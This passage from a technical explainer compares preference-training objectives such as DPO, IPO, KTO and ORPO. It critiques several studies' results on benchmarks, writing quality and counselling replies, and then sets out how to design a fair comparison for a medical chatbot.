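| Tsai and Chen, doctors' replies | Rejected | 27.3 | 23.8 |
| Tsai and Chen, soothing rewrites | Chosen | 44.5 | 37.7 |
| Liao, human replies | Chosen | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Vo and colleagues, verified translations | Chosen | 50.9 | 65.4 |

Overlap with the references fell in both dialogue studies, even when the references resembled the chosen responses. The chosen and rejected responses differed broadly in tone or topic, so a model could widen the margin between them by becoming warmer or avoiding old topics, without moving closer to the wording of the reference. In the translation data, by contrast, the rejected translations were close copies of the chosen ones, so a model could distinguish them only by their exact wording.

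Translation also leaves less room for different wordings than conversation does, but some details in a medical chatbot's reply, such as a drug's name, its dose or the time of an appointment, are more like translation. A developer could reasonably check those details for an exact match with the reference and leave the rest of the reply to human judges.

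## How much depends on the objective and how much on data and settings

Many comparisons of DPO, IPO and KTO use a single training run for each objective, so a gap between two models may come from the objectives themselves or from settings that happened to suit one of them. Studies that try many settings for each objective find little difference between DPO and IPO, while changing the data or settings under one objective can shift results considerably.

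### Training with and without SFT

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term. They applied each objective to Mistral-7B twice, once after SFT on UltraChat (a set of 200,000 model-written conversations) and once without SFT. Every run used about 63,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback.

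On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as judge, KTO scored highest after SFT. Without SFT, KTO and CPO scored about as well as a model trained only with SFT, while DPO and IPO scored worse. This may be because the KTO and CPO losses raise the probability of good responses, which can teach a base model how to answer a question, while the DPO and IPO losses only have to separate the chosen response from the rejected one.

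The results on tests with known answers were very different. Each cell shows the percentage score after SFT, then without it. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 |
| DPO | 30.6 / 36.0 | 44.8 / 51.2 | 59.9 / 63.1 |
| IPO | 31.3 / 19.9 | 41.4 / 52.3 | 59.9 / 62.4 |
| KTO | 34.7 / 42.2 | 45.9 / 53.0 | 59.5 / 62.3 |
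| CPO | 27.9 / 34.2 | 45.1 / 50.0 | 59.1 / 62.6 |

Skipping SFT gave higher scores in every case except IPO on GSM8K. But Saeidi and colleagues don't report scores for Mistral before any training, so SFT on UltraChat may have lowered them. The same doubt applies to their tests on Mistral-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. It scored 49.5 on TruthfulQA after further SFT and between 63.9 and 68.2 after training with the four preference objectives. Saeidi and colleagues credit preference training with a large gain in truthfulness, but without the original model's score, the gap could equally be due to SFT lowering truthfulness.

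The study's conclusion that KTO consistently beat the other objectives is too strong. On Mistral-Instruct, IPO had the highest MT-Bench score, at 7.60 against 7.51 for both DPO and KTO, and the study gives no margins of error. Its table of reasoning tests after SFT lists DPO's average as 65.6, below the SFT model's 66.1, but that figure is DPO's average on the question-answering tests. DPO's seven scores in the reasoning table average 68.3, close to KTO's 68.8. KTO's clearest lead is on GSM8K.

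Saeidi and colleagues used the same settings for every objective, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.0000005. This does not guarantee a fair comparison, because the same $\beta$ has different effects in different losses. In tests by Grinsztajn and colleagues, 0.1 was not the best value for either form of IPO. KTO's developers recommend starting at ten times this learning rate.

All four objectives scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Saeidi and colleagues take this as evidence that preference training needs little data after SFT. However, they made one pass through each dataset with eight examples per step, so training took about 125 updates on 1,000 pairs and about 7,900 on the full set. Over-optimisation during the longer runs would produce the same pattern.

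### Searching for each objective's best settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) did far more tuning for *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared eight objectives, starting from the same SFT models and training on the same preference pairs. For most objectives, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ with three or four learning rates each. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

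DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise objectives, whose preference loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. This is true of ORPO once its SFT term is made a separate stage, as it was here. The other four objectives are pointwise, with a separate term for each response. Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test KTO, but they did test the pointwise objective APO-Zero, the anchored loss described earlier, which equals KTO's loss when KTO's reference point is fixed at zero.

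The table shows percentages for each objective at its best settings. GPT-4o compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. The AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-adjusted win rates for two sizes of Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The last column gives a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems.

| Objective | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
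|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 24.0 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO (pairwise) | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero (pointwise) | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
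| ASFT (pointwise) | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

DPO and IPO score almost the same. IPO leads by 1.4 points on the larger Llama model, but this could be due to chance, since both scores have a standard error of about 0.8. DPO is slightly ahead in mathematics.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise objectives is more convincing. On the larger Llama model it averages 5.1 points, and no other division of the eight objectives into two groups of four gives a larger gap. There are 70 such divisions, so the p-value is 1/70 (0.014). A separate experiment on Mistral-7B gave the same split on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. But on the smaller Llama model the gap on AlpacaEval 2 was only 0.5 points, and on summaries almost every objective won over 90% of comparisons.

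Tuning mattered more than the choice between DPO and IPO. Adding an adjustable $\beta$ to ORPO and ASFT, which originally had none, raised their win rates on the larger Llama model by 3.5 and 8.3 points. Across the four summarisation and UltraFeedback experiments, the best $\beta$ ranged from 0.003 to 0.05 for DPO and from 0.001 to 0.005 for IPO, which corresponds to IPO target margins of 500 down to 100. A study that ran both at the common default of 0.1 would have missed the best setting for each, at least as scored by a model judge.

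Judging an objective by its single best run can also overstate its performance. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on the larger model, but its three best runs average 25.7, the lowest of the four pairwise objectives (IPO averages 27.1, SimPO 27.0 and DPO 26.2). The team chose the best settings using the same benchmark it reports, which favours objectives whose results vary a lot from run to run.

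How SFT was done also made a large difference. Gorbatovski and colleagues first ran ORPO in its original form, which combines SFT and preference training in one stage, and it scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2. It scored 24.1% when SFT was a separate first stage, about the same as DPO's 23.4% in that experiment. Using only 5–10% of UltraChat for SFT was enough to reach at least 95% of the score with the full dataset.

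### Why pairwise objectives might win more often

A pairwise loss $L$ ignores any change that the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $r_w$ and $r_l$, have in common:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_w} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial r_l} = 0$$

For APO-Zero, the same sum is

$$\beta\big[\sigma'(\beta r_l) - \sigma'(\beta r_w)\big]$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. This is zero only if the two log-ratios are equally far from zero. For Model C in the running example, with log-ratios of −10 and −15 and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about −0.005, so raising both responses together would reduce the loss.

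Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise objectives use some of a model's limited capacity to shift all the scores for a prompt up or down, which leaves less for ordering the difficult pairs. They tested this by training tiny networks on artificial data in which some prompts had higher average scores than others. Pairwise objectives were more accurate when the network had three hidden units, but not when it had more than four or when all the prompts had the same average score. Measurements on the real language models fitted this explanation for the larger Llama model and were mixed for the smaller one, so it is plausible but not well established.

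If this explanation is right, the pairwise objectives' insensitivity to changes shared by both responses raises their win rates but also allows likelihood displacement. A model judge may miss the factual errors that can follow, and no people judged the outputs. The results are good evidence that DPO and IPO can win more comparisons than some pointwise objectives, but they don't show which objective best preserves other aspects of text quality.

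### Writing scores on small models

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the few direct comparisons of DPO and KTO on writing. The researchers trained three chat models of three to four billion parameters on versions of UltraFeedback, using LoRA, one pass through the data and the same learning rate for both objectives. GPT-5.4-mini scored the models' answers to MT-Bench prompts in eight categories, including creative writing and role-play. The table gives scores out of 10.

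| Model and category | Before training | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B, writing | 3.80 | 2.90 | 4.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, writing | 6.70 | 6.30 | 6.80 |
| Qwen3-4B, writing | 7.35 | 7.50 | 7.05 |
| SmolLM3-3B, all categories | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all categories | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.31 |
| Qwen3-4B, all categories | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.28 |

On SmolLM and Llama, writing got worse with DPO and better with KTO. On Qwen it was the other way round. The averages don't show this. The clearest case is SmolLM, where DPO and KTO have the same overall score but differ by 1.65 points on writing.

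That gap may still be noise. Sinha and colleagues report 80 judged turns per model, or about ten per category. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of ten has a margin of error of about 1.75 points. Using the same prompts for both models should narrow that margin, but Sinha and colleagues give no confidence intervals and don't mention repeated training runs. The reversal on Qwen is even smaller, so these figures can't show that the better objective for writing depends on the model.

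In the study by Sinha and colleagues, ORPO cut Llama's overall score from 6.33 to 2.12, although Gorbatovski and colleagues found ORPO among the best objectives on a larger Llama model. Sinha and colleagues trained ORPO with a single, untuned setting at ten times DPO's learning rate, so the drop may be weak evidence about the objective itself.

The researchers were mainly interested in what happens inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using a model's internal activations. On Llama, its accuracy was 84% before preference training, 96% after KTO and 80% after DPO. Yet DPO had a slightly higher MT-Bench average than KTO, so a clearer internal distinction between good and bad responses did not bring better answers overall. The test examples also seem to have come from each objective's own version of the dataset, which could account for part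 of the difference in accuracy.

### The same objective with different rejected responses

Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, kept the objective fixed and changed the responses it trained the model against. They studied motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about changing a habit such as drinking. When a client argues against change, the counsellor should acknowledge the client's view without arguing or dropping the subject. Counsellors can fail by confronting the client, for example with warnings and unrequested advice, or by agreeing that there is no need to change.

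The study measures relational attunement, which is how well a reply respects the client's position and freedom to choose, and goal persistence, which is how well it stays focused on the change the client might make. A developer building a more attuned counsellor would want training to increase attunement without changing other qualities, including persistence.

Chen and colleagues took 298 moments of client resistance from counselling transcripts and built preference sets that shared a pool of good responses but differed in the rejected ones. They trained Qwen3-8B with DPO ($\beta = 0.5$) on sets of 499 to 996 pairs. A model judge then compared each trained version's replies with the original model's at 142 moments from sessions on other topics. A tie counted as half a win, so 0.50 means parity. Brackets give 95% intervals.

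| Version of Qwen3-8B | Goal persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no training | 0.45 [0.37, 0.53] | 0.81 [0.74, 0.87] |
| SFT on the good responses | 0.35 [0.28, 0.43] | 0.52 [0.44, 0.60] |
| DPO, rejecting capitulation | 0.52 [0.44, 0.60] | 0.53 [0.45, 0.62] |
| DPO, rejecting both | 0.42 [0.34, 0.51] | 0.58 [0.50, 0.66] |
| DPO, rejecting confrontation | 0.40 [0.35, 0.45] | 0.61 [0.56, 0.65] |

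Training against confrontational replies made the model more attuned but less persistent. In one example, a client plays down drinking five or six beers over an evening. The untrained model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about it. The DPO model calls the client's remark a good point and drops the concern. Pushy replies also tend to keep the conversation on the subject, so training against them can remove both pressure and persistence.

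The last row of the table combines three training runs. Its intervals are somewhat too narrow because all three runs used the same 142 test moments, but the loss of persistence was consistent across them. Persistence also fell in all three runs on each of two other models, with average win rates of 0.39 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.38 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama gained some attunement in exchange (0.55), but Qwen2.5 gained almost none (0.51).

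SFT on the good responses alone lowered persistence to 0.35, with no clear gain in attunement. The good responses may therefore have been less persistent than the untrained model's own replies, which may explain some of the drop in persistence under DPO. They can't explain all of it, because DPO with capitulation as the rejected response used the same pool of good responses and did not lower persistence.

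### Why rejecting capitulation did little

Before training, Qwen3-8B capitulated in 8.5% of its sampled replies and confronted the client in 35%. The figures were 3% and 60% for Qwen2.5, and 7% and 24% for Llama. Training can do little to reduce capitulation in a model that seldom capitulates. DPO can widen the margin by making capitulating replies even less likely, but this barely changes what the model writes. Chen and colleagues also tested the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, so a change among unlikely replies would not show up.

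The evidence is better for Qwen3 than for the other two models. Capitulation was so rare for Qwen2.5 and Llama that the set using it as the rejected response had only 20 and 47 pairs respectively, compared with 499 for Qwen3. With so few pairs, a lack of change is unsurprising. Llama became slightly less persistent, with 17 wins, 36 losses and 89 ties.

Chen and colleagues add that DPO changed the model's behaviour only when the rejected responses included its own failures. When a different model was instructed to write all the rejected responses, Qwen3 learned to rank about 80% of training pairs correctly, but its replies scored 0.48 for persistence and 0.54 for attunement, both close to parity. This would be expected if the model already avoided such replies before training.

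However, an appendix reports the same two scores for a pilot run that used one pass through the data instead of three, half the learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.1. It attributes them to too small an update. The study gives two explanations for what appears to be one result. To separate them, the team would have to train on the scripted responses with the later settings.

The results of Curci and colleagues suggest that varied sources and good labels matter, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* suggests that good chosen responses do too. The counselling study adds that a rejected response has to show a fault the model actually has. For example, if a medical chatbot is already warm but often too vague, another thousand curt rejected replies will probably teach it little. A developer should therefore sample a few hundred replies from the starting model and count its faults before writing any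 pairs.

### What the prompt's result can and cannot prove

The prompt was a single sentence that told the untrained model to reflect the client's position and respect their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. It raised attunement far more than DPO did. Chen and colleagues conclude that it did so without the loss of persistence, and so that the loss comes from the optimisation rather than from attunement itself.

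The evidence for that conclusion is incomplete. The prompted model won 62 comparisons on persistence, tied 3 and lost 77, a win rate of 0.45. The interval from 0.37 to 0.53 includes both 0.50 and DPO's result of 0.40, so prompting may not have worsened persistence at all, or may have worsened it as much as DPO did. The difference between the two results is 5 points in the prompt's favour, with a 95% interval from about −5 to +14 if the results are independent.

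It is fairer to compare DPO and the prompt at similar levels of attunement. With $\beta = 0.05$, DPO's attunement rose to 0.73 and its persistence fell to 0.26, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.34. The prompt reached 0.81 on attunement and lost some persistence too, but it kept clearly more than DPO, with its whole interval above DPO's. This DPO result comes from a single training run.

The prompt also had an advantage in the test, because it instructed the model to honour the client's autonomy and the judge had to pick the reply that better "honors the client's autonomy". A model that takes the instruction literally may win by adding a phrase such as "it's your choice".

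How well the judge measures persistence is also uncertain. Three people with counselling training scored 96 replies, and their average agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.13 for persistence and 0.42 for attunement. One of them gave high persistence scores to pushy replies, which the scoring guide warns against. In a separate set of 50 side-by-side comparisons, the majority of the three agreed with the judge in 76% of decided cases on persistence and 71% on attunement. That supports the general direction of the results but not small differences. The study also scored single replies, so it could miss persistence when a counsellor concedes a point to return to it later.

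### Designing a fair comparison

A developer who wants to know whether DPO, IPO or KTO does the least harm to a medical chatbot's text should start every run from the same SFT model and use the same prompts and responses. For KTO, the developer would split each pair into two responses, labelling the chosen one desirable and the rejected one undesirable. Testing whether KTO does better with real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data would need a separate experiment. To show whether preference training was worth doing, the comparison should also include the starting model, the starting model with a good prompt, and a model that has had extra SFT on the chosen responses.

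Each objective should get the same number of runs, with ranges of settings that suit it. Using the same learning rate and a $\beta$ or $\tau$ of 0.1 for all three would only appear to treat them equally. The ranges should include at least four values of $\beta$ or $\tau$ and three learning rates, with higher rates for KTO. The report should also state whether IPO sums or averages log-probabilities over tokens.

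An objective can look better than another simply because more settings were tried for it. Suppose every setting is equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 6 runs will score about 1.3 points too high on average, and the best of 24 about 1.9. Developers should therefore choose settings on one set of prompts, test them on another, and repeat the selected runs with different random seeds.

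The next step is to compare the objectives at equal gains in behaviour. The invented figures below show the gain in warmth and the factual precision for two objectives at three settings.

| Setting | DPO, warmth gain | DPO, precision | KTO, warmth gain | KTO, precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.91 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.87 | 8 | 0.89 |
| Strong | 15 | 0.80 | 12 | 0.85 |

KTO is more precise than DPO at every setting, but it also adds less warmth. At a warmth gain of 10, halfway between KTO's medium and strong settings, its precision would be about 0.87, the same as DPO's. KTO's apparent advantage comes entirely from comparing a weaker change with a stronger one. This estimate assumes that precision changes linearly with warmth, which may not be true, so the developer should train a KTO model at the intermediate setting and measure it.

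People should then compare the matched models' replies directly, in random order and without knowing which objective produced which reply. They should judge warmth and writing quality separately, and doctors should check the medical content. People still need to judge warmth because the automatic score used to match the models may differ from their ratings. Some of the test should use whole conversations, since good single replies do not guarantee a good dialogue.

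Automatic scores are good enough for narrowing down the settings, so people only have to judge the three matched models. Testing four values of $\beta$ or $\tau$ with three learning rates takes 36 training runs across the three objectives. To rule out a win rate below 45%, the developer needs at least 400 independent prompts for each of the three pairings, or 1,200 comparisons in all. Ruling out smaller losses, or rare but dangerous advice, would take many more.
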